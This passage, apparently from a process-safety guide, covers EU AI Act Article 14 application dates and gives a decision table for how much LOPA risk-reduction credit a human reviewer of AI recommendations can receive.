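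The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and Article 14 was originally due to apply to the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Companies should check the current text for the date that applies to them, but the reviewer's PFD will not change when Article 14 takes effect.

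### Choosing the credit

An analyst can work down the table below and stop at the first row that fits. A PFD of 1 means no credit. If a row fits only some of the dangerous recommendations, the analyst should treat those as a separate scenario and continue down the table with the rest.

| What the analyst finds | PFD to use | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can fail without making a recommendation | 1 | Add a check that doesn't wait for the AI |
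| The reviewer caused the error, or relies on the same false data | 1 | Use another person or a separate measurement |
| The reviewer can't finish in time, or can't stop the action | 1 | Hold the action until the review is complete |
| The problem is new and has no written limit | 1 | Use a more detailed method than LOPA |
| Nobody has tested the reviewer on the current model's errors | 1 | Test with the AI's output in view |
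| The PFD is above 0.1, including everything shared | 1 in a simple LOPA, or the measured value in a fault tree | Redesign the review or add a fixed limit |
| The PFD is 0.1 or lower, but the review is not part of a SIF | 0.1 | Give a credit of ten and retest after every relevant change |
| The site needs a credit above ten | Below 0.1 only if the whole function meets SIL 1 | Compare the cost with an automatic trip |
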